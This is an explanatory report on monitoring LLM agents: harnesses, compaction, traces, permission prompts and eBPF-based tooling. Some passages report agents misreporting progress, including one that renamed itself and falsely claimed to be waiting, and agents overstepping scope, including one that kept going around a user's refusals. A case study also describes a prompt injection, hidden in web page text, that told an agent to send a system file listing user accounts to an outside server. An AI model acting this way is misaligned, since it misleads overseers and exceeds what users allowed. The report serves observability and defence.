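# Tracking internal state and multi-step progress in LLM agents: visibility, guardrails and the limits of current tooling

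## What is an agent's state, and what counts as progress?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug in a codebase or rearranging a trip, without a person typing each instruction. The model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which people use mainly for programming, both work this way.

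Someone who hands a long task to an agent wants to know how far it has got, and whoever is responsible for the systems it touches needs a way to keep it within rules while it runs. Tracking progress and enforcing rules both depend on what information is available while the agent works and who can see it.

### The agent loop

The ordinary program around the model is called the *harness* (some writers say "scaffold" or "runtime"). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness first builds an input from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts such as the current folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the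 output to the earlier input, and sends everything back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of these cycles.

The model's reply has no effect until the harness acts on it. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the reply "a request, not a decision", and most means of control sit between the request and its execution. The model itself also keeps nothing between calls. Codex sends the full history every time, so whatever the model "remembers" at step 60 is text that the harness has sent again.

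In Codex, the model normally ends the loop by sending a message instead of another tool request. Joshi, who built a desktop harness and catalogued 30 decisions that such programs have to make, lists the other ways a run can end: the user presses Stop, the run reaches a step limit (about 100 in his harness) or a spending cap, a safety rule halts it, or something fails permanently. Unless the harness records why a run ended, a completed run and one that ended early look the same afterwards. The fact that an agent has stopped is therefore weak evidence that it has done the job. Joshi's own harness once stored a reply as complete even though the connection had closed before any signal that the reply was finished.

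### The context window

A model's *context window* is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, including both input and output. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are fragments of words. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive simulation of a Claude Code session, uses a window of 200,000 tokens. Standing instructions take up 4,200 of them at the start. Every tool result adds more, and a long task can fill the window.

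Harnesses deal with this by *compaction*, which replaces the history with a shorter version meant to represent it. The harness in the agent benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after each tool result whether the text has passed a threshold for compaction. In early versions of Codex, the user triggered compaction manually and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now compacts automatically, and the shortened history includes an encrypted item that stands in for the model's understanding of the conversation so far. Developers can't read that item in the log.

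Compaction matters for tracking because it rewrites the only account of the task that the model has. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". Nothing crashes, and the model then works from a false premise. Joshi's remedy for standing rules is to reload them from their source after each compaction, so they do not depend on the summary. There is no equally simple remedy for facts about the task, because often no other copy of them exists.

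*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the length of a task, measured in sequential decisions, from the length of text a model can attend to (its context window), and both from whether information survives between sessions. A harness can fit a very long task into a small window by summarising heavily, at some risk to correctness, while a system with a huge window can still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

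### Three things that people call "state"

Engineers use "state" to mean the outside world, the text the model reads, or the numbers inside the network. Wang and colleagues distinguish these three meanings when they classify where errors occur. Much confusion about "seeing what the agent is doing" comes from conflating them.

**The outside world** means the files, database entries, bookings, accounts and sent messages that the task is about. Anyone with access can inspect it, for example by opening a file or querying the database. The model has only what its tools returned when they ran. If a colleague edits a file a minute later, the model's copy is out of date, and nothing in the copy shows that.

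**The text record** holds the messages, tool requests, results, notes and plans from a run. The complete sequence of messages, requests and results is the agent's *trajectory*, and a stored version with timed entries is a *trace*. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan, which is also part of the text record, so ticking off an item changes only text. The harness holds the record, so a developer who runs the harness can read most of it. A user sees only what the interface displays, which is usually less. Anthropic's simulation, for example, labels the standing instructions "You never see it." Even the developer can't read some of the record. For example, OpenAI's service returns the model's reasoning to Codex as a short summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

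**The numbers inside the network** are its *activations*, the values the model computes during a call to produce each token. After the call, the machine discards them or caches some to save work on the next one. For a closed model, only the provider can record them, while anyone with the hardware can do so for a model with published weights. A customer who uses a model over the internet gets text, not activations. Even when recorded, activations are hard to interpret because the numbers come without labels.

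### Progress and the progress report

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with a criterion for checking whether it has been reached. Under this definition, progress is a fact about the world, namely which parts of the task are done, open, blocked or cancelled. A *progress report* is the agent's statement about that fact. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for testing. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

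An invented example shows how an agent's state and its progress can differ. A user asks an agent to move Friday's dinner for eight to a different restaurant.

| Step | What the tool returned | The agent's plan | The world an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a free table | "Available, 19:00" | done | The table was free at the time |
| 2. Book it | "Request received" | done | The restaurant wanted a deposit within 30 minutes, and the request lapsed |
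| 3. Cancel the old booking | "Cancelled" | done | The old table is gone |
| 4. Email the eight guests | "8 messages queued" | done | Seven arrived; one bounced to a mailbox the agent never opened |

The agent reports four steps out of four, but the party has no table, and seven people have directions to a restaurant that isn't expecting them. Every tool reply was accurate as far as it went. The agent's mistake was to treat "request received" as "done", and step 3 made that mistake serious. A score of "two and a half steps out of four" would also mislead, because cancelling the old table was only worth doing if the new one was secure.

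An agent can also report that an action failed when it succeeded. Suppose the booking goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent reports a failure, tries again, and books a second table. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, LIMBO, in which leading models repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes when the first was still in progress or the system had delivered it a second time.

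Both kinds of mismatch occur in measured runs. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), most runs that left the world in the wrong state also reported success. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *APIFlow-Bench*, a benchmark of long chains of requests to simulated web services. Of the 219 failed runs on its longest chains, excluding tasks that no model ever passed, 169 (77%) put the services into the correct final state but returned an answer that the grader rejected, for example because a value was wrong or missing. Nearly all of those 169 runs came from two of the nine simulated worlds, so the percentage reflects particular tasks more than agents in general, but the runs do show that an agent can complete the work and still return a wrong answer.

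Activity is a poor measure of progress. Wang and colleagues describe a released run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A step counter would have kept rising throughout the 22-minute run, but only two of the 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and neither brought the task closer to completion.

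The definition is hard to apply to some steps and tasks. Searching and reading don't change the environment, so the evidence of progress is in the trace. Other tasks have no agreed criterion for completion. Anthropic notes, for example, that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive. It is still possible to check facts about the work, such as whether the agent opened the sources it cites, but "60% done" has no clear meaning for such a task.

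### Why the middle of a run matters

If a task needs *N* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent of one another, then the chance that all of them succeed is

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p^{N}.$$

If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. About 40% of runs contain an error by step 50, which is roughly 62% of the runs that contain one by step 100. A person who checks only the finished result learns about these early errors after the agent has built at least 50 more steps on them.

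The assumption that subtasks succeed or fail independently is doubtful. Wan and colleagues tested it by measuring how often 19 models passed each subtask alone and multiplying those rates to predict how often they would pass chains of 20. They predicted a pass rate of 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4% of the chains. Part of the gap comes from grading, since a chain passes if its last subtask and certain earlier dependencies are right. Passing runs made a median of 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks, so they can hardly have performed every subtask separately. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to correlation, because a model that copes with the early part of a simulated world tends to cope with the later part.

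Errors also seem to cluster within a run. Wang and colleagues cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They add that harder tasks may explain some of the difference.

The formula also leaves out repair, which may matter more than the error rate. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about six in ten have not failed. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment, but in any run, repair requires a person or program to notice the error while the run is still going.

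Errors may occur well before a run visibly fails, which leaves time to notice them. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### Where observability and guardrails attach

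*Observability* is how well people can tell, from the records a system produces, what it is doing and has done. A *guardrail* is any mechanism outside the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions and can stop or change them.

Observability and guardrails both attach to the harness, because everything that passes between the model and its tools goes through it. For observability, the harness logs each handover, recording the input it sent, the reply it got, the tool it ran, the result and the reason for stopping. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) adds links from each action to its cause, and running totals of steps, tokens and errors. A guardrail can screen the input before the model reads it or the reply before the user does. It can also check a tool request before the tool runs, in which case it is called a *gate*, or limit the loop's total steps or spending.

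A guardrail covers only the actions that pass through it. The sandbox Bolin describes restricts which files and network connections a command can reach. It applies to Codex's own command-line tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

In the dinner example, anyone who read the log in time would have seen "Request received" beside an item marked done. A gate could have blocked the cancellation in step 3 until a query to the restaurant returned a confirmed booking. The lapse happened in the restaurant's system, outside the loop, so no log or guardrail in the harness would have registered it unless something had later queried that system.

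## What do people who build and use agents say they need?

Builders usually examine a run after it has gone wrong, to find out which step caused the failure. Users watch the agent work and have to decide whether to allow its next action. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed both groups since early 2025. The samples are far from random and some are tiny, but participants in most of the studies complained that agents produce plenty of output and that the few facts a person would act on are hard to find in it.

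### Short runs and human checks

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents already have real users and collected 306 responses to an online survey between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. The systems came from 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

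Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of their agent's tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each task but not which task comes next. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

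The teams gave reliability as the reason. In the survey, 38% chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, as the top development challenge, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The teams can't make the model fail less often by themselves, so they limit the damage a failure can do. One team's agent diagnoses faults in live systems but has read-only access, so it produces a bug report for an engineer. Other teams release an agent to their own colleagues before releasing it to customers.

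Human review is also the most common way to verify outputs. Of 31 respondents, 74% use human reviewers, 52% use a *judge* (here, a language model that grades another model's work) and 42% use fixed rules. Respondents could tick several methods, so the 74% is the share that uses human review at all, although Pan and colleagues describe it in their abstract as primary reliance. For many tasks, no other quick signal exists. A programmer can compile and test an agent's code within minutes, but the insurance team learns of a mistake through a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval.

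A limit of ten steps probably reduces the need for better visibility, because a person who steps in after ten actions can read all ten. That limit may not last, since the interviewed teams used 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Pan and colleagues also warn against reading their percentages as fixed rates. Their respondents came largely through professional networks and events at Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas.

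### What builders can't find in their logs

Most builders already record something. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026) reports a public survey of 1,340 people, run from 18 November to 2 December 2025. About 89% had some form of observability for their agents, but only 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, so roughly a quarter had observability that didn't show them individual steps. Evaluations on test sets were less common, at 52%. LangChain sells a product for observability and evaluation, LangSmith, and advertises it at the end of the report. Its survey also probably reached its own customers more easily than other people.

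People can have a trace and still be unable to use it. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM Research, surveyed 38 practitioners online in January 2025. Of these, 60% said the available analytics tools did not meet their needs, and 77% found it hard to identify the root cause of a problem. Most (76%) wanted analysis that would help them understand the agent's flow, meaning which steps it took in which order.

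They want it because the flow changes from run to run, so a builder who understands one run can't assume the next will look the same. About 80% called this variation a major challenge. Moshkovich and colleagues illustrated it by giving a calculator built out of agents 50 inputs, five times each. On plain arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary between repeated runs, but the number of model calls did, with a standard deviation averaging 45% of the mean.

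An open question about respondents' main pain point produced five themes:

- They could not reconstruct what an agent had done, or find patterns across many failed runs.
- They wanted agents transparent enough for clients to trust.
- Models ignored instructions, skipped tools they should have called, and returned the wrong format.
- Systems of several agents were hard to tune, because a change in one prompt had effects elsewhere.
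- Frameworks changed too quickly for anyone to choose one with confidence.

One respondent complained of "too much information" in the logs, which made it hard to extract insights. These themes deserve somewhat less weight because the question asked for a pain point that "could be addressed by analyzing its runtime behavior", which steered people towards the paper's subject. Also, most respondents worked in research departments, and only a few were testing agents or maintaining them in production.

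Two sets of interviews show what the difficulty is like in practice. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers for an hour each before designing a debugger called AGDebugger. The developers' teams of agents exchanged 50 to 100 or more messages on a single task, and the developers printed everything to a text file and read it afterwards. Typically the agents had made a reasonable plan and carried out the first few steps correctly, then got stuck on one step, which spoiled the rest. The developers wanted to pause a run, move through it message by message, and go back to the last point where it was still making progress. Four of the five complained that they had to start again from the beginning after every change to a prompt or a tool, and since the same error might not recur, a single restart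 was little evidence that the change had worked.

For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners from their own multinational organisation, again before building a tool. Seven were developers and two were domain experts with little background in AI. One participant added print statements to the code by hand because the logs were incomplete. Another couldn't tell whether a fault came from the agent or from the ordinary code that processed its output. A third noticed that agents carry on after an obvious failure: "it will basically keep doing it, even though nothing went right." Among other things, participants asked for a clean display of which agent did which task with which inputs and outputs, a way to trace a failure to one agent, and checks on intermediate results.

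Neither paper's sample can show how common a problem is. One had five people from a single company, all users of the same agent framework and two of them core contributors to it. The other had 12 people from another company. Both papers also present a new tool, which gave the researchers a reason to look for problems it could solve. The accounts are still useful as descriptions of specific failures, and the two groups independently asked for breakpoints, where a run stops so that a person can look at its state.

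Developers raise rather different complaints when no researcher has asked them. *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (Asgari, Panichella and colleagues, 2025) draws on 3,191 posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 64,098 issues (bug reports and requests) from 18 agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A statistical program grouped the texts by vocabulary, and the researchers checked samples of 343 posts and 382 issues by hand. They sorted the results into five kinds of difficulty: installing and connecting the software, retrieval and memory, controlling the order of execution, getting models and tools to agree on formats, and keeping the system running.

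Few of the Stack Overflow posts are about observability. It shares a subtopic with integration and services that accounts for about 4% of the posts, while conflicts during installation account for 22%. This doesn't refute the surveys, because developers don't need a trace until their agent starts, and a forum mostly records the problems that stop them from getting that far. It does suggest that surveys on observability make the need look more prominent than it is in a developer's ordinary week. The questions on controlling execution are fewer but harder, and 88% of them have no accepted answer.

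In the GitHub data, 44.9% of issues about enforcing policies and templates were still open, against 12.5% of all issues. The category includes prompt templates and format checks as well as guardrails, so the figure does not measure guardrail issues alone. One project may also explain much of the backlog. RAGFlow, a system that retrieves documents for models, had about 3,000 open issues out of some 6,200, and this category is one of the two that dominate among projects of its type.

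### What users understand and what they allow

People who use coding agents encounter the problem of control in *permission requests*, when the harness pauses to ask a person to allow or refuse an action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners deal with these requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes, and based a survey on the recurring answers. The survey drew 115 valid responses, but only 107 of those people answered the questions on permissions, because it ended early for anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

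Of the 115, 73% said they fully understood what their agent does and 24% said they partly did. The interviewees were less sure, and almost half described partial understanding or none. People mainly understood what they could see. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me." Even people with a technical background were unclear about how the agent chooses its next action, when it decides to ask, and where the data goes. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of a task, made this worse. One interviewee said there was no way to see what subagents were doing or what instructions they were following.

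People gain this kind of understanding by checking the agent's work. In the survey, 74% of respondents reviewed its changes by hand, 67% looked at its reasoning, logs or trajectory, and 39% used another tool or agent. Even so, 63% of the same respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

When a request appears, 48% said they read it carefully, 34% skim it and 21% approve by default. Many look at one detail, such as the file it names. What they will allow depends on the kind of action and also on the setting:

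| Response to a request | What prompts it (share of 107 respondents) |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access (98%); an isolated environment (82%); a clearly bounded scope (81%); trust in the tool or vendor (57%); safeguards against risky actions (55%) |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files (69%); an action that does not fit the task (67%) |
| Would never allow | Sensitive data (62%); email or other personal information (59%); administrator rights over the machine (56%); deletion (23%) |

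Respondents said they take more care when a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and when it is unexpected (64%). But a third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Experiments are needed to tell whether approvals given in that state protect anyone. Salerno and colleagues sensibly conclude that software should not treat a long record of clicking "allow" as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

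As the row about fit with the task suggests, most permission settings don't cover whether an action fits what the user asked for. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It also changed others, and it had permission for every edit. Another interviewee was debugging with Codex and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. "No" might have meant "don't run this command" or "don't solve the problem this way", and the prompt gave no way to say which. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people express both. They also suggest that a prompt should show whether and how the action can be undone, because their interviewees worried less about deletion when they had a backup.

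People combine several ways of overseeing agents. Of survey respondents, 69% interrupt or redirect an agent as it works, 52% check the result at the end, 50% set limits beforehand, and 40% let it run with little monitoring. The mix depends on the stakes and the deadline. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Reasoning text is among the first things people stop reading, and 42% sometimes skip it because they are short of time, tired, or faced with too much of it.

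When asked what they would like to have, 57.9% of the 107 respondents chose persistent information or audit logs, 56.1% finer controls over permissions and resources, 47.7% more transparency about the agent's activity, and 45.8% a view of what it had accessed. In the interviews, one person wanted every command logged to create an audit trail. Another imagined a map of the file system showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". Others asked for risk levels on requests, separate settings for each project, and a single list of the permissions in force.

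The order of the four wishes means little. Even a random sample of 107 answers would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample came through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, which may have attracted people with strong opinions. Respondents also mostly chose among options drawn from interviews with 18 people. All the answers are self-reported, and such answers can be inconsistent. For example, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

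### The file names in Claude Code

Claude Code used to list the files the agent was reading. Anthropic changed the default display to show only a count, such as "Read 4 files", and in early 2026 some users objected on GitHub and the forum Hacker News. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, answered them at length.

The objectors wanted the file names so that they could intervene early. One said that seeing them had often let him interrupt and supply missing context, which saved thousands of tokens. A chief technology officer explained that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business, and that an agent picks the wrong part about once a day. He watched only the first few seconds of a run, to check that the agent was looking in the right place, and then moved on to other work. Another user watched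 for times when an agent had lost a fact through compaction and began searching an entire directory tree for it. He would press Escape, but would have preferred the agent to ask him. Several people pointed out that a count alone doesn't help with these decisions, because it doesn't show whether the agent chose the right files.

Anthropic defended the condensed view as a response to the growing volume of output. Cherny wrote that when Claude Code first came out, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but that it now often ran for minutes, hours or even days on his own code. Longer runs mean more tool calls, and a terminal has little room to show them. Users had often told the team that the output overwhelmed them. Anthropic had tried the condensed view internally for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. He acknowledged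 that the change had "missed the mark" for some. By then the team had altered the "verbose" setting to show file paths without the rest of the detail, and he said they probably should have renamed it.

The permission study offers support for both sides. Only 26% of respondents watch which files an agent reads, which fits Cherny's claim that most users can do without the names, and the 42% who sometimes skip the reasoning fit his worry about overload. But the users in this thread wanted a short piece of information while they could still act on it, and had not asked for full output. The new default saved space by removing that information and kept a number that few of them could use. A Hacker News thread mostly attracts people annoyed enough to write, so it can't settle how many users shared the problem.

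### Six needs

The requests from all these sources reduce to six.

| Need | What people asked for | Who asked |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | A lasting record of commands and changes | 57.9% in the survey by Salerno and colleagues; builders interviewed by Wang, Koh and colleagues |
| What it touched | Names of files read; a view of the resources accessed | 45.8% in the same survey; the Claude Code users |
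| Where it is | The step it has reached; the last point at which it was making progress | Developers interviewed by Epperson and colleagues |
| Why | The cause of a failure or of a wrong choice of tool | 77% of respondents to Moshkovich and colleagues struggle to find root causes |
| How to stop it | Pausing, stepping, rewinding, retrying from a chosen point | Both groups of interviewed builders |
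| How to bound it | Limits by folder, tool or project; refusals that cover a whole approach | 56.1% in the permission survey; the teams in Pan and colleagues practise it |

The needs trade off against one another. The Claude Code users wanted to know what the agent touched so that they could stop it in time. A file name that appears an hour later would serve as a record but come too late for them to intervene. Better bounds reduce the need to watch the agent at all. One respondent to the permission survey wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time, and the teams with read-only agents have made a similar choice. But a builder who has to repair an agent after it fails within its bounds still needs an explanation.

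Almost everyone in these samples builds software for a living. Pan and colleagues cover agents in insurance, banking and customer service, but they asked the people who build these agents, not the clinicians or clerks who use them. Someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant, as in the earlier example, can't read a code change or a shell command and may need quite a different kind of record.

The third need, knowing how far the work has got, matters most for following a long task but has the least evidence. None of the four wishes in the permission survey concerns progress. Programmers may not miss this information, since they can see the changed files and run the tests, or the survey may not have offered it as an option. The developers who wanted to return to the last point of progress had to find it by reading through the messages.

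## What do traces record, and can they show where a run went wrong?

Most of the builders in these surveys record their agents' runs, but many still can't find the cause of a failure in the records. This is partly because the records are so large, and partly because engineers build them in ways that can leave out the cause.

### How a trace is built

A trace consists of *spans*, each describing one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A span has a name, a start and end time, an identifier and a set of labelled fields. Every span except the outermost one also holds the identifier of its *parent*, the span that started it. All the spans of one run share a trace identifier, so software can gather them and use the parent identifiers to display them as a tree.

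Engineers devised this method for web services, where one click may set off work in dozens of programs on different machines. It depends on *context propagation*. A program that sends a request attaches the trace identifier and its own span identifier, and the receiving program copies them onto the spans it creates. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that does the same for teams of agents. When a planning agent hands its plan to a coding agent, the message carries the identifiers, so a reader can match the sent message to the received one. If a program on the way drops the identifiers, its work ends up in a separate trace, and a reader can't see what requested it.

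Spans are easier to search if everyone gives them the same names and fields. OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral open standard for such records, publishes conventions for both. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists separate spans for creating an agent, invoking it, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model call's span combines the operation and the model.

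The invented trace below follows those conventions and uses a simplified version of the dinner example. The user has already found a free table at the new restaurant, so the agent only has to book it, cancel the old reservation and tell the guests.

| Span | Parent | Name | Seconds | Selected fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent dinner_agent` | 0.0–14.2 | Status OK |
| 2 | 1 | `chat model-x` | 0.1–3.0 | 4,310 tokens in, 62 out; reply requests `book_table` |
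| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool book_table` | 3.1–3.9 | Status OK; result "Request received" |
| 4 | 3 | `POST /bookings` | 3.2–3.8 | Response code 202 |
| 5 | 1 | `chat model-x` | 4.0–6.8 | 4,395 tokens in, 58 out; reply requests `cancel_booking` |
| 6 | 1 | `execute_tool cancel_booking` | 6.9–7.5 | Status OK; result "Cancelled" |

Span 1 covers the whole run, including the emails to the guests, which the table leaves out. Span 2 is the first call to the model, which takes in 4,310 tokens and returns 62. Those 62 tokens contain a call to `book_table`, which the harness runs in span 3. Span 4 is the request that the tool sends to the restaurant's server, so its parent is span 3. The server's response code, 202, means that it has accepted the request but hasn't finished acting on it. In span 5 the harness calls the model again. The input has grown by 85 tokens, of which 62 are the model's earlier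 reply and 23 are the tool's result. This time the model returns a call to cancel the old booking, and span 6 is that cancellation.

Every status reads OK, because that field only records whether an operation ended without an error. The evidence of the mistake is the code 202 and the words "Request received", and a reader has to know what they mean at this restaurant. The trace has no entry for the request lapsing half an hour later. The parent links show which operation started which, but not that the agent cancelled the old table because it assumed the new one was confirmed. A reader has to infer that from the order of events, or from the model's written reasoning if the trace includes it and the reader trusts it.

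### Field names that keep changing

OpenTelemetry has not finished its conventions for generative AI. It moved them into their own repository in June 2026 so that they could develop separately, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists what changed in OpenTelemetry's conventions between versions 1.37 and 1.41. The field for the model's provider changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Version 1.41 added fields for reasoning tokens and split the span for invoking an agent into two kinds. OpenTelemetry asks existing tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default and offer the newer ones as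 an option. This protects existing dashboards, but it also means that two well-maintained programs in one company can describe the same model call with different fields, and a search for one name will miss the other.

There are rival conventions as well. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, name OpenLLMetry and OpenInference alongside OpenTelemetry, and found that none had wide adoption for agents. They also found little support for recording behaviour such as planning. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a single format for three kinds of record:

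- *Operational* records cover the calls that the agent's program makes to its own functions, with their timing.
- *Cognitive* records cover prompts, replies and any reasoning text the model returns.
- *Contextual* records cover web requests, database queries and file access.

AgentTrace wraps each public function in the agent's program to log its start and end. All three kinds of record carry trace and span identifiers. AlSayyad and colleagues say the overhead is low, but they report no measurements of it or of whether the records help anyone find a fault.

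The agent spans that OpenTelemetry lists describe operations. None of them marks part of a task as finished, so a reader has to infer progress from the operations. A builder can add a progress field, but then has to decide what fills it in. If the agent does, the field records only the agent's own account of its progress and the time it was reported.

### What to keep

A harness such as Codex sends the full history with every model call. If each step adds *c* tokens and the log stores every input in full, then after *N* calls it holds

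$$c(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{cN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 1,000 tokens a step and 100 steps, that is about 5 million tokens of log for 100,000 tokens of distinct text. Storing only what is new at each call avoids the repetition. After compaction, though, the log has to store the shortened history in full, since otherwise no one can see what the model was actually working from.

The records are long even without any repetition. Zhang and Agrawala (2026), in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*, note that the log of one session with a coding agent may exceed ten thousand lines, and that tool output usually takes up most of the tokens. A company that runs thousands of agents may not want to store all of it. Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest sampling runs at random, recording more when something looks anomalous, and choosing which records to keep. They don't measure what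 is lost. Suppose a fault affects one run in 1,000 and a company keeps 1% of its runs at random. Out of 10,000 runs, ten will have the fault, and there is a 90% chance that the company keeps none of them. Keeping every run that raises an error would catch crashes but miss the dinner run, which raised none.

Traces also collect private data, because they contain whatever the tools returned. A full trace of the dinner run would hold the addresses of eight guests. For message text, llmmas-otel has fields for a short preview and a *hash*, a fixed-length fingerprint that shows whether two texts are identical without storing either. Hashes protect short, predictable text badly, since anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. They also remove evidence that helps find faults. If the dinner trace stored only hashes, the phrase "Request received" would be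 lost, and the code 202 would be the only remaining sign that the booking was not final. No one has published figures on how many faults builders miss because they trimmed their traces like this.

### What a launched program does

A span for a tool call describes the call itself. If the tool runs a command, the span may show that the agent ran a build script and that the script succeeded. The script can also start other programs, open files and connect to other machines, but the span doesn't record this activity because it doesn't pass through the harness. Security monitoring tools can record every file a process opens, but without the model's messages they can't distinguish an agent that is doing its job from one that is following an attacker's instructions.

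*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that records both an agent's messages to and from the model and its actions on the operating system, then links the two. It uses eBPF, a feature of the operating system's core (the kernel) that lets an administrator attach small, safety-checked programs to chosen events without changing the software being monitored. One set of these programs copies messages to the model before the encryption library encrypts them, and replies after it decrypts them. Another set records when a process starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. To keep the volume of data manageable, AgentSight follows the processes that descend from the agent and discards everything else inside the kernel.

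AgentSight then links system events to model replies. It traces each process back to the agent that launched it. It also looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear both in the reply and in a later system call. A second language model reads the joined record and writes an assessment. Zheng and colleagues say these signals "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong, because a time window also catches unrelated events. If a script waits ten minutes before it acts, AgentSight can still trace it to the agent, but may have nothing to link it to a particular reply.

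AgentSight's overhead looks small. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer, and compiling a project 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. The 4.9% difference is about one second on a 23-second task, so with three runs each, chance variation may account for some of it.

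The evidence that AgentSight finds problems comes from three case studies:

- An agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text. The text told the agent to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the run as a likely attack.
- A research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. The second model identified the loop and the error behind it.
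- Six coding agents worked on one repository. The record, which ran to 3,153 events after merging, showed them waiting for one another and retrying because of locked files.

These cases show that the joined record can contain what a reader needs, but not how often misses or false alarms occur. The second model was instructed to act as a security analyst, and it had to read text written by an attacker, which could mislead it too.

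AgentSight observes only the machine it runs on, so it too would have missed the lapsed booking. It also worsens the privacy problem, because its probes at the encryption library copy every message in readable form.

### Naming the faulty step

Even a complete record has to be interpreted. *Failure attribution*, or root cause localisation, means identifying the step that made a run fail and, in a team of agents, the agent responsible. Two benchmarks from 2025 address this task. Who&When focuses on finding the decisive agent and step behind a failure, and TRAIL focuses on locating errors in structured traces. Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude from this research that failures often spread over long traces and are hard to locate by reading alone.

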